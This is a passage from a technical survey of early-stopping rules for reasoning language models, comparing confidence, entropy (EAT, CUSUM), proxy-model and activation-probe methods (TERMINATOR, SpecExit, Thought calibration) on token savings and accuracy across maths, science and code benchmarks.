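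Cheng and colleagues tested SABER on mathematics and science questions with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It cut reasoning tokens by 30.2–39.8%, and average accuracy was 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than with full reasoning. In the same tests, DEER cut tokens by 22–27% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The extra answers made up only 3.8% of SABER's tokens. On OlympiadBench, answers in correct traces became steadily more resistant to the challenge, while those in incorrect traces stayed unstable. This suggests that the challenge detects some wrong answers in which the model is highly confident.

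SABER's lead over DEER depends partly on tuning. Cheng and colleagues chose α separately for each model and benchmark. On the two benchmarks where they compare values of α, their main results use the one that scored highest, which was 0.3 on OlympiadBench and 0.7 on GSM8K. Using 0.7 on OlympiadBench lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.1 points, to below DEER's on all three models, though SABER still used fewer tokens. An operator with a mix of easy and hard questions would have to use one value for all of them or estimate each question's difficulty first.

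### Why confidence says little about code

The first tokens of a code answer are usually predictable whether or not the model has solved the problem. In HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, each question supplies the function's name and arguments, so the answer can begin by copying them, and the model will be almost certain of those tokens. SABER limits each answer to 10 tokens, which could run out before the function's body begins, and its tests included no programming tasks.

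Averaging confidence over the whole program has a different problem. Yang and colleagues noticed that long stretches of code follow fixed patterns, such as a last line that returns the result, and that these near-certain tokens dilute the effect of uncertain ones on the average. For example, a model might give 99 tokens of a 100-token program a probability of 1 and give the remaining token, which decides whether a loop ends at the right place, a probability of 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.995 and the geometric mean is 0.993. Both exceed the 0.97 threshold that Yang and colleagues used for code, so the program passes. They suggest applying the threshold only to key tokens, but that requires a way to identify them.

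DEER still did well in their own programming tests. With the 14B model, it shortened the reasoning by 62.7% on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call functions from many software libraries, it shortened the reasoning by 67.1% and lost 0.2 points. It did much worse when Min and colleagues ran it on 880 LiveCodeBench problems. It saved 1.6% of the 7B distilled Qwen model's tokens and lost 2.2 points of accuracy. On the Nemotron model, it saved 19.3% and lost 7.6 points. After Min and colleagues adjusted PUMA's redundancy threshold for code, PUMA saved 18–19% on the same two models and lost 0.5 to 1.5 points.

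## Measuring uncertainty with the model itself or with a small open model

A confidence rule requires the model to write at least part of an answer at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues avoid this by appending the end-of-thinking marker and measuring the entropy of the next-token distribution, without generating a token. They call this entropy EAT ("entropy after think"). Any model given the trace can compute it, including a proxy model.

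### The entropy of one token

At each checkpoint, the software appends the marker and a new line to a copy of the question and trace, then runs the model for one step. EAT is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If one token has a probability of 80% and another has 20%, EAT is 0.50 nats. The rule still needs control access because the software has to insert the marker. Wang and colleagues also tried the entropy of the next token in the trace itself, which needs no marker, but it was noisier and didn't track accuracy.

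One token can be informative because the entropy of a whole answer is a sum that starts with EAT:

H(a₁, …, a_N) = H(a₁) + E[H(a₂ | a₁)] + … + E[H(a_N | a₁, …, a_N₋₁)]

None of the terms is negative, so a high EAT means that the whole answer is uncertain, but the answer can also be uncertain when EAT is low. In the question about Allen's age, for example, Qwen3-32B's provisional answers included 112, 119 and 109. A model that writes numbers digit by digit could assign almost all its probability to "1" as the first digit and still split it among the three answers.

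The first token may also be part of the phrasing instead of the answer. Wang and colleagues had to add "The final answer:" after the marker to make EAT informative for models from early 2025, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For newer models, EAT was informative without the phrase, though adding it helped slightly. They leave open why EAT tracks accuracy, and whether certainty about the first token leads to certainty about the rest.

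### Waiting for the entropy to level off

EAT usually starts high, falls as the model reasons and levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. The stopping rule looks for this levelling off, using a moving mean M and a moving variance V that it updates at every paragraph break:

M ← (1 − α)M + α·EAT

V ← (1 − α)V + α(EAT − M)²

The second formula uses the updated mean from the first. The weight α controls how quickly old values lose influence, and 0.2 worked well on most problems. The rule stops the model when V falls below a threshold δ.

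In this invented example, the mean M is 1.00 and the variance V is 0.040 when EAT drops to 0.50 and stays there. The new mean is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90. The new variance is 0.8 × 0.040 + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.90)² = 0.064. The next two updates work the same way.

| Checkpoint | EAT | Moving mean | Moving variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | – | 1.000 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.0640 |
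| 2 | 0.50 | 0.820 | 0.0717 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.756 | 0.0705 |

The drop raises the variance, which then declines slowly. If δ is 0.001 and EAT stays at exactly 0.50, the rule stops the model at the 25th checkpoint after the drop. With a checkpoint every 100 tokens, the delay is about 2,500 tokens.

The example also shows that the rule tests whether the entropy is stable, not whether it is low, so a model that keeps giving one token 80% probability and another 20% will eventually pass the test.

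M and V both start at zero, so their early values are unreliable. The first version of the algorithm therefore can't stop a trace before the 20th paragraph when α is 0.2. This wait would rule out any saving on many easy questions, such as the GSM8K problems in the Step-Tagging tests, whose traces were mostly shorter than 20 paragraphs. A later version corrects for the bias caused by starting at zero.

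Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the average entropy over a whole provisional answer and a different test. They describe a high-entropy phase that drops abruptly into a low-entropy one. The drop came 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. Part of the abruptness in their averaged graph comes from lining the traces up at the steepest fall before averaging, but they report the same pattern in individual traces.

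Xu and colleagues warn that a rule with a simple threshold can react to a brief dip in entropy during the first phase. Their rule, CUSUM (cumulative sum), instead adds up evidence over several checkpoints:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + log(f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ)))

Here Hᵢ is the entropy at checkpoint i, and f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of entropy in the first and second phases, estimated from 100 earlier traces. The sum rises when the entropy looks typical of the second phase and falls towards zero otherwise. The rule stops the model when the sum reaches a threshold. Unlike the variance test, it responds to the level of the entropy, so it shouldn't stop a model whose entropy is stable but high.

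On three models and three hard benchmarks, CUSUM averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for full reasoning, 59.8% for DEER and 58.7% for Dynasor. The paper reports a token saving of 11.1%, but its average token counts give 10%. Xu and colleagues didn't compare CUSUM with EAT, so the results don't show whether the better test makes up for the computation needed to generate answers.

### Savings on mathematics

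In the latest version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report that EAT reduces token use by 12–22% on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without lowering accuracy. An earlier version gave 13–21%. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, both distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They recorded one trace per question and used the 128 answers sampled at each paragraph to calculate how accurate the model would be if stopped there.

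EAT was compared with static budgets at the same accuracy. This is a harder baseline than full reasoning, which most of the savings reported for DEER and Dynasor are measured against. A static budget also shortens the longest traces, so EAT had to save tokens by varying the amount of reasoning by question.

But Wang and colleagues capped traces at 10,000 tokens. When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-4B-Thinking reason for longer on AIME 2025, it averaged 22,613 tokens. The cap must have cut off many AIME traces before the model had finished, so "without lowering accuracy" means compared with those shortened traces. Wang and colleagues also plotted results for 40 values of δ, from 1 down to about 2 × 10⁻¹², whereas an operator has to choose one value in advance.

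Wang and colleagues compared EAT with two more expensive signals:

- **Confidence over five tokens.** The model writes the first five tokens of an answer, and the software takes the geometric mean of their probabilities. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, this worked about as well as EAT but cost five times as much to compute. It is the signal behind DEER, but without DEER's checkpoints at "Wait", so the result doesn't show that EAT matches DEER as a complete rule.
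- **The number of distinct answers.** The model writes 8, 16 or 32 answers at each checkpoint, and the rule stops when they contain no more than one, two or three distinct answers. This needs only text and control of the trace. It worked well only with 16 or more answers, and generating them used more tokens than the reasoning did. With fewer answers, the rule missed some of the disagreement and stopped too early. Even one full answer took more than 50 times as long as computing EAT.

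Independent evidence is scarce and less favourable. The audit by Nguyen and colleagues classifies EAT but doesn't test it. *interwhen* (2026) tested it on three models and five benchmarks, including mazes, number puzzles and code, and found that it often saved almost nothing. The paper promotes a rival rule that stops when the model restates the same answer several times within its trace, so there was less reason to tune EAT well. Most of the tasks are also unlike the competition maths on which EAT did well.

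*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, compares EAT with answer confidence, token count and, on one model, an activation probe. None of these signals was the most efficient at every error rate a user might accept.

### A small model reading a larger model's trace

If the reasoning model's probabilities are unavailable, a proxy model can compute EAT instead. The operator passes the question and the trace so far to the proxy, formatted as if the proxy had written the reasoning, and appends the proxy's end-of-thinking marker. The larger model keeps reasoning, and the operator interrupts it only when the variance test passes.

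Wang and colleagues also used a 1.5B model to stop the 70B Llama in this way, and the method again matched the accuracy of a static budget with fewer tokens. The 1.5B model and the 8B model could also stop Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A proxy can be useful even to an operator who hosts the large model, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may run across many machines, and adding a component to that system can be harder than running a small model on a single consumer graphics card.

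In these tests, the proxy was used only to decide when to stop, and the larger model then answered from its own shortened trace. Wang and colleagues could arrange this because they ran both models. An operator who uses a proxy doesn't need the larger model's probabilities, but still needs its raw trace and a way to make it answer from the shortened trace.

### Eight questions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

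Wang and colleagues also tried a proxy on a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the first eight questions of AIME 2025. They accessed Claude through OpenRouter, and the trace arrived in blocks of about five tokens. After every 20 blocks, or roughly 100 tokens, a local copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking computed EAT, with α at 0.2 and δ at 0.001.

The rule stopped the trace on every question that Claude eventually solved except question 7, and saved at least a minute each time. Computing EAT on one Nvidia L40S graphics card took far less time than waiting for the next 100 tokens, so the checks could run as the trace arrived and added no delay.

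The experiment is good evidence that a local model can keep up with a commercial one, and that EAT can level off on text from another company's model. It is weak evidence about accuracy, because Wang and colleagues recorded only one trace per question and one answer at each checkpoint, and later AIME questions are usually harder. Even if all seven other questions were solvable and every stop gave the correct answer, the true error rate could be as high as 35% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), assuming the seven were a random sample.

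The experiment covered only eight questions because each cost $20–30. Most of that went to the evaluation, which required an answer from Claude at many points in the trace. An operator using the rule would need only one answer. The experiment can't currently be run on the leading closed models because their APIs hide the raw trace.

Results with entropy signals can also weaken when other researchers repeat them. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reran a study of a different signal, whether entropy falls steadily from step to step. The original study reported that the first two changes in entropy captured 76% of the accuracy gap found with the whole trace. In eight new combinations of model and benchmark, the figure ranged from −2% to 85% and was 56% or lower in seven of them.

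### What the proxy's entropy measures

A proxy's entropy measures whether the text so far is enough for the proxy to answer, not whether the original model's answer has stabilized. If the proxy becomes certain later than the original model, the rule wastes tokens. If it becomes certain earlier, the rule may stop the original model before it has the correct answer.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested how well one model can use another's reasoning. They had a separate model remove any explicit statement of the answer from complete traces, then gave the traces to five models. The table shows accuracy for three of the five on 100 MedCalc-Bench questions, which require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes.

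| Reasoning supplied | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| The model's own | 14% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B's | 26% | 44% | 43% |

The 1.5B model answered more questions correctly with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning than with its own, but it was still much less accurate than GPT-OSS-20B. A proxy this weak may remain uncertain after the larger model has enough reasoning to answer. The 7B model matched GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with the same reasoning, so a proxy doesn't have to be as large as the model that produced the traces. An operator should still check that the proxy can use those traces.

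GPT-OSS-20B did just as well with no reasoning at all. On many of these questions, it evidently could either find the answer from the start or work it out in the response. A proxy can't detect this until it shows in the larger model's text, so the larger model may write a whole trace it didn't need.

The opposite error can occur when the proxy knows more than the reasoning model, or when the trace leads the proxy to a wrong answer. Pal and colleagues found that sharing a trace raised agreement between pairs of models on MedCalc-Bench from 25% to as much as 66%, and that some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers. A proxy may therefore become certain of a mistake that the original model is about to correct. The effect could be stronger in practice, because a live trace also explicitly states provisional answers, which Pal and colleagues removed. The variance test gives some protection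 because EAT has to stay stable over many paragraphs.

These results concern final answers from complete traces, whereas EAT measures entropy partway through. They show how the two models can diverge, but not how often a proxy would stop at the wrong time. An operator who hosts the reasoning model can measure that rate by computing EAT with both models on saved traces and comparing where each would stop.

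A summary makes the proxy's task harder. If the summary leaves out an intermediate value, the proxy may be unable to finish the calculation even though the reasoning model can. If it presents a tentative result as a conclusion, the proxy's uncertainty may drop too soon. Wang and colleagues used Claude's raw trace, so their results don't carry over to summaries.

### Unsolvable questions

EAT often fails to level off when the model can't solve the question. On GPQA-Diamond, the variance stayed above the threshold for many such questions, and the model used its whole budget of 10,000 tokens. The main results for this benchmark include only questions on which the model's accuracy ended above 80%. On the full set, EAT was no more efficient than a static budget, which Wang and colleagues consider preferable for these questions. An operator can't apply the same 80% filter because nobody knows in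 advance which questions the model will solve.

The full set also includes questions on which accuracy falls as the model reasons. On these, EAT either didn't stabilise or stabilised after the best stopping point. *Conformal Thinking* handles questions the model is unlikely to solve by adding a second threshold, which ends the reasoning when confidence rises too slowly.

Such a threshold may stop the model too early on questions that look hopeless but only need more reasoning. On some MATH-500 questions, EAT was still high and unstable at 10,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues note that the model might have solved them if it had continued.

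### Code and tool calls

EAT has the same weakness on code as answer confidence, because a program's opening is predictable whether or not the program works. In two LiveCodeBench solutions that Nguyen and colleagues compared, the first 20 tokens contained only imports and function declarations. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation. EAT could measure uncertainty over a longer stretch of the program, but generating that stretch at every checkpoint would remove its main advantage.

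One suggestion is to ask a small model whether the reasoning so far is sufficient and use the probability it gives to "yes". FlashThink already has a second model make a similar judgement. When Nguyen and colleagues asked the reasoning model itself for a sufficiency score within its trace, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on maths and science fell from 82.1% to 53.9%. The small model would get the sufficiency question in a separate prompt, which worked better for Xiang and colleagues.

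Wang and colleagues also tested EAT on requests that the 8B model could meet with a single round of tool calls (structured commands to other software). They appended an opening square bracket after the marker so that the next token would begin the call. EAT tended to stabilise as accuracy levelled off, but the model usually had the right call very early, and most of its errors were in formatting. More reasoning sometimes fixed those errors and sometimes made them worse. Wang and colleagues therefore claim no advantage for EAT on these tasks and recommend turning thinking off.

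## Training a classifier on hidden activations

An activation rule scores the hidden activations that the model already computes as it writes. Unlike most probability rules, it doesn't have to insert text at each checkpoint, but the activation probe that does the scoring has to be trained on traces with known stopping points.

### Building the rule

The work has six steps:

1. Run the reasoning model on a set of training questions and save the traces.
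2. Label many points in each trace according to whether stopping there would have been right.
3. Record the model's activations at those points, from one or more layers.
4. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
5. Compare layers and classifier sizes on questions kept out of the training.
6. Choose the score above which the rule stops the model.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, which Dong and colleagues use for an activation rule of their own. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

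p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation vector, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. With weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 and a constant of −1, the vector (1.0, 0.4, 1.5) gives a sum of 1.4 and a score of 0.80. At the next checkpoint, the vector (1.2, 0.1, 1.9) gives a sum of 2.19 and a score of 0.90. A rule with a threshold of 0.85 stops the model at this second checkpoint.

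Labels are often noisy because a model may give different answers from the same unfinished trace. *BLADE* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had the model answer 16 times at each checkpoint and trained only on checkpoints where all 16 answers were correct or all 16 were wrong.

The same study also compared probes on different layers. Qwen3-8B averaged 76.8% on five maths benchmarks with full reasoning. Stopping early with a probe on the last layer alone lowered this to 71.6%. A probe on four selected layers lowered it only to 75.2% and used slightly more tokens than the last-layer probe. Using several layers mattered more than selecting them carefully, since four layers picked at random gave 74.6% with about the same number of tokens.

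### Three ways to label a stopping point

The label used to train the classifier determines when the stopping rule ends the reasoning. In an invented trace, the correct answer is 109. The model computes 119 just before checkpoint 3, generates text questioning that answer, and finally returns 119.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 109 | 119 | 109 | 119 | 119 |
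| Label: the provisional answer is correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label: it matches the final answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label: the final answer has appeared in the trace | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a perfect probe for correctness, the rule stops at checkpoint 2 and returns the right answer, which the model would have lost by reasoning to the end. But if the model never finds the correct answer to a question, every label is 0 and the rule never stops the reasoning early. Training the probe also requires an answer key.

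A rule based on matching stops at checkpoint 3 and returns the same wrong answer as full reasoning. This rule needs no answer key and can stop the model on questions the model will never solve. Learn-to-Stop used a stricter version of the matching label, which is 1 only after the answer has changed for the last time (checkpoint 5 here).

The third label also leads to a stop at checkpoint 3, but the label never returns to 0, so a rule that misses that checkpoint can still stop the model later. To assign this label, someone has to find where in the text the model first works out its final answer. The label doesn't exist if the trace never contains that answer, as may happen with an essay. It also doesn't account for cases where the model could have answered before writing the answer down.

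On multiple-choice questions, a probe can predict the answer itself, so the model doesn't have to give one. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), stopping the reasoning when such a probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the original performance on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens.

### Scoring answers that the model has already written

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer in the model's trace is correct. They split each trace into chunks, starting a new one at any paragraph with a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "another way". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the answer key. The researchers merged chunks that had no answer into the nearest one that did.

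The probe reads the last layer's vector for the last token of a chunk. Zhang and colleagues trained one for each combination of six models and four datasets, using at most 1,000 questions each time. The models were QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets were GSM8K, MATH (the collection that MATH-500 comes from), AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, 1,000 questions yielded 6,259 chunks. The researchers considered small neural networks as well as linear probes, and picked the smallest of the ten most accurate, which was linear in 15 of the 24 cases.

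Two measures describe how good such a probe is. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well the scores work as probabilities. It is the average gap between score and accuracy across ranges of scores, weighted by the number of answers in each range. If 100 answers have scores around 0.9 and 80 of them are correct, the gap for that range is 0.10.

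The table gives both measures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with the AUC first. Each row is one probe, tested on all four datasets.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

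On the data they were trained for, the probes did well in maths and less well in logic. The best probe, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on AIME, had an AUC above 0.9. Zhang and colleagues describe the calibration error as below 0.1, but this holds for 18 of the 24 probes. The other six had errors of 0.10 to 0.14, four of them on AIME.

The GSM8K and MATH probes are almost interchangeable. The KnowLogic probe separates correct from wrong AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME (0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error is 0.31, three times that of the AIME probe. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore correspond to a quite different chance of being correct on AIME, and an operator who changes subject may need to reset the threshold even if the probe still separates correct from wrong answers.

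A stopping rule also depends on how often the answers the probe approves are correct. On AIME, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's probe classified 85% of answers correctly, but only 37% of the answers it approved were correct. Most answers in that test were wrong, so a probe could reach high accuracy mainly by rejecting them. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, 88% of approved answers were correct.

### Stopping at the first trusted answer

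Zhang and colleagues tested a stopping rule on MATH with the same Llama model, capping traces at 10,000 tokens. The rule stops at the first written answer whose score exceeds a threshold and returns that answer. The model scored 88.6% with full reasoning. A threshold of 0.90 kept that accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 lowered accuracy to 88.2% with 24% fewer tokens.

The baseline was a fixed exit, which always returns the m-th written answer, whatever its score. When both methods used similar numbers of tokens, the probe was up to 5 points more accurate. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, the probe scored 87.4% and the fixed exit about 82.5%. The probe must therefore be distinguishing between answers.

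The test used recorded traces, and Gemini had already identified which chunks contained an answer. Stopping a model during generation would require a way to find those chunks with less compute, or a probe trained to work at checkpoints without an answer. The training and test questions also came from the same collection, which is the easiest case for a probe.

The researchers also used the activations at the end of each earlier paragraph in a chunk to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. Accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer and was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk. These figures are weak evidence on their own, since 77% of the training chunks had correct answers and a probe could score about as well by predicting that every answer is correct. But the AUC, which doesn't have this problem, also rose as the answer approached, so the activations may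 contain some information about an answer before the model writes it.

### Setting the threshold with a statistical test

Zhang and colleagues reported results for several thresholds but gave no procedure for choosing one in advance. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide such a procedure in *Thought calibration*. They used s1K-1.1, a collection of 1,000 difficult maths and science questions with traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and split it into 500 questions for training, 450 for setting the threshold and 50 for testing.

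They divided each trace into steps at paragraph breaks, using only sections with "wait" or "but". For each step, they averaged the last-layer vectors of all its tokens, compressed the result to 256 numbers and gave it to a linear probe. The rule averages the probe's scores over ten steps. The researchers trained probes for three properties:

- the provisional answer is correct;
- the provisional answer matches the one after full reasoning;
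- the step attempts an answer but adds nothing new.

A second model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the labels.

The threshold comes from a method called Learn then Test. The operator picks a tolerated error rate δ and an allowed chance ε that the procedure will choose a threshold with a higher error rate than that. Starting with the strictest threshold, the operator counts the wrong stops k among n calibration traces and calculates how likely so few would be if the true error rate were δ:

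p = P(Binomial(n, δ) ≤ k)

If p is at most ε, the threshold passes and the operator tries a looser one. The operator uses the last threshold that passed before the first failure.

Take 100 calibration traces, with δ at 10% and ε at 5%. In this invented example, the first three thresholds pass.

| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stops out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
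| p | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.206 |

The operator uses a threshold of 0.85. At 0.80, only 7% of stops in the sample were wrong, but the true rate could easily be above 10%. Wu and colleagues weight errors by the probe's score instead of counting them.

If a wrong stop means any stop that changes the final answer, the guarantee also limits the lost-correct risk, because a correct answer can only be lost if the answer changes. Like Maxwise's guarantee, the guarantee holds only if users' questions resemble the calibration questions.

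On the 50 test questions from s1K-1.1, the method cut reasoning tokens by more than half for all three models, and by up to 60%, with little effect on accuracy. Each question is worth two percentage points of accuracy. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, the method saved at most 20%, and on MATH-500 it only matched a static budget.

The matching probe transferred better than the correctness probe, although the correctness probe was trained with an answer key. The correctness probe was overconfident and exceeded its error limits. In one trace, the matching probe's score was 0.72 when the Llama model first reached the correct answer of 63. The score fell to 0.48 while the model checked its work and rose to 0.99 when the model returned to 63.

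*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) sets its statistical threshold using only calibration checkpoints where stopping would have given the correct answer, so that the rule accepts a chosen share of them, such as 90%. As defined, this procedure limits how many good stopping points the rule misses, although the paper describes it as a limit on incorrect early exits. The procedure uses no data from bad stopping points, so the rule could accept most of those too.

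### TERMINATOR: finding where the final answer first appears

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) used the third label and a much larger training set. For each reasoning model, they collected about 110,800 traces on maths, programming and science questions. A separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, extracted the final answer, found the passage where the reasoning first arrived at it, and checked that the passage contained the answer. Simple text matching doesn't work because a number such as 42 may occur many times in a calculation before it becomes the answer.

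The process worked for 75% of the traces from Qwen3-8B. The traces it failed on were longer, with a median of 5,691 tokens compared with 3,037, so the training data underrepresent long reasoning. The researchers inspected 30 of the resulting positions on harder test questions and found 29 correct. Collecting and labelling the traces took about 1,416 GPU-hours per model.

The probe is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small classifier on top. Unlike a linear probe on one vector, the copied layer can combine information from the whole trace so far. Replacing that layer with a simple network lowered the classification score by 10–17%. The probe scores every token, and the stopping rule inserts the end-of-thinking marker when at least six of the last ten scores exceed 0.7. The same threshold applies to every subject, so an operator doesn't need calibration questions.

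These are the researchers' own results for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full → stopped | Average reduction per trace | Reduction in average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1% → 90.7% | 55% | 52% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% → 69.4% | 29% | 24% |
| HumanEval | 94.9% → 95.7% | 30% | 28% |
| GPQA | 58.0% → 55.7% | 14% | 12% |

The paper's headline range of 14–55% is the average reduction per trace, which counts short traces as much as long ones. The reduction in average tokens is closer to what an operator would save. The rule works very well on MATH-500 but lost 5 points on AIME. On two of the other three models, it also lost 4 to 6 points on AIME, and on the third, Ministral-3-8B, it lost more than 10.

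Nagle and colleagues also retrained the correctness probe from *Thought calibration* for Qwen3-8B. It saved 6% per trace on MATH-500 and 18% on AIME, and was less accurate than TERMINATOR on both. TERMINATOR had far more training data, including earlier AIME questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

They tried to isolate the effect of checking every token by training a version that checks only at paragraph breaks. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks fell from 77.9% to 61.9%, and they concluded that token-level checks are necessary. But this version also shortened traces by 76%, compared with 32% for the original. They kept the threshold the same, and a higher one might have recovered much of the accuracy.

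On a sample of MATH-500 questions, TERMINATOR cut the average time per question from 33 to 14 seconds, even though the extra layer slowed token generation by 11%. The test ran one question at a time because the vLLM prototype doesn't yet support batching, which a busy service needs.

### SpecExit: a signal from the draft model

Some operators already speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass instead of generating them one by one. In principle, this does not change the large model's output. Some draft models already take the large model's hidden activations as input, so they can also predict when to stop reasoning.

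Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SpecExit*, extended the matrix that converts the draft model's activations into token scores:

Wh = [W_tok h, W_conf h, W_prog h, W_rem h]

The first part gives the usual token scores. The other three give a confidence level, the share of the necessary reasoning completed so far, and the number of tokens still needed. Producing these numbers takes almost no extra computation and never requires prompting the model for a provisional answer.

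To create the training data, the researchers inserted the end-of-thinking marker after each paragraph of a saved trace and found the earliest paragraph after which the model gave its original final answer. They treated everything after that paragraph as redundant. Unlike TERMINATOR's label, this one can mark a stopping point before the answer appears in the text.

The rule checks three signals at paragraph breaks, after smoothing each with a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.1. It stops the model when the confidence is above 0.8, the completed share is above 0.3 and the predicted remainder is below 200 tokens. If the smoothed confidence is 0.70 and the raw value jumps to 0.95 and stays there, the average takes five updates to pass 0.8. Without smoothing, the rule saved more tokens, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 86.3% to 80.4%.

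| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, full → stopped (tokens saved) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, full → stopped (tokens saved) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.3% → 93.8% (54%) | 76.4% → 75.3% (67%) |
| MATH-500 | 96.6% → 96.8% (29%) | 81.8% → 80.6% (71%) |
| AIME | 86.7% → 90.0% (9%) | 36.7% → 36.7% (63%) |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9% → 89.6% (15%) | 74.4% → 81.7% (51%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.7% → 68.7% (22%) | 43.6% → 46.0% (23%) |
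| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 95.6% → 94.5% (68%) | 49.9% → 50.3% (74%) |

The abstract reports an average reduction of 66%, which matches the Llama model's saving on GSM8K compared with speculative decoding alone. Adding up the average token counts for all six benchmarks gives a saving of 56% for the Llama model and 20% for the Qwen model. Neither model lost much accuracy.

The running times show the benefit of avoiding provisional answers. On GSM8K with the Qwen model, DEER used 32% fewer tokens than full reasoning but took 48% longer. SpecExit took about half as long as full reasoning, though part of that speedup came from speculative decoding. On AIME, SpecExit used 10% fewer tokens than speculative decoding alone but took 10% longer.

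### Moving to a new model or subject

A stopping rule that uses activations requires open weights, or a provider willing to run the probe on its own servers. It also requires a new probe for every model, because models represent information differently. Nagle and colleagues don't expect their probe to work on another model family without further training, and it is built for one model's last layer.

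Using fewer traces reduces the resources needed for retraining but increases the risk of overfitting. With 500 training questions, one of the correctness probes in *Thought calibration* had an AUC of 0.94 on its training data and 0.79 on the calibration data. *NEAT* (2026) avoids training by monitoring how individual neurons' activations change, but it still needs access to the model's internals.

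Evidence is mixed on whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. Akgül and colleagues trained one maths probe per model and used it unchanged on CommonsenseQA, where it saved up to 70% of the tokens and slightly raised accuracy. A similar probe that Fu, Peng and colleagues built for two Qwen3 models saved only 11–15% of the tokens on maths, with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) trained probes on MATH-500 to detect when three models had committed to an answer. On other tasks, the probes signalled a stop too early in 0–21% of traces.

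A probe applied to a new subject can also stop too late. When Nagle and colleagues trained a version of TERMINATOR only on programming and tested it on GPQA, it shortened traces by just 4%. Stopping late wastes money but doesn't lower accuracy, so an operator should measure both the savings and how many correct answers are lost on the new subject.

A probe's score is harder to interpret than a repeated answer or a count of phrases. A high AUC shows the activations contain something that predicts the label, but that something could be the difficulty of the question or the length of the trace. The probe that Xie and colleagues trained, for example, seems to have relied partly on details of GSM8K. Looking at which layers matter doesn't help much either. When Fu, Peng and colleagues repeated their layer selection ten times on Qwen3-8B, they got mostly different layers each time, with almost the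 same AUC.

An operator can rule out some simpler explanations for the classifier's performance by training a second classifier on the token count alone. If the two perform about equally well, the activations offer no benefit over a static budget.

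## Telling when a model has settled on an answer

If a probe can predict a model's final answer halfway through the trace, the second half looks unnecessary. That conclusion can be too quick, because "the model has an answer" can mean four different things:

- a probe can decode the answer from the model's activations;
- the model would give the answer if someone interrupted it;
- the trace states the answer;
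- the answer is correct.

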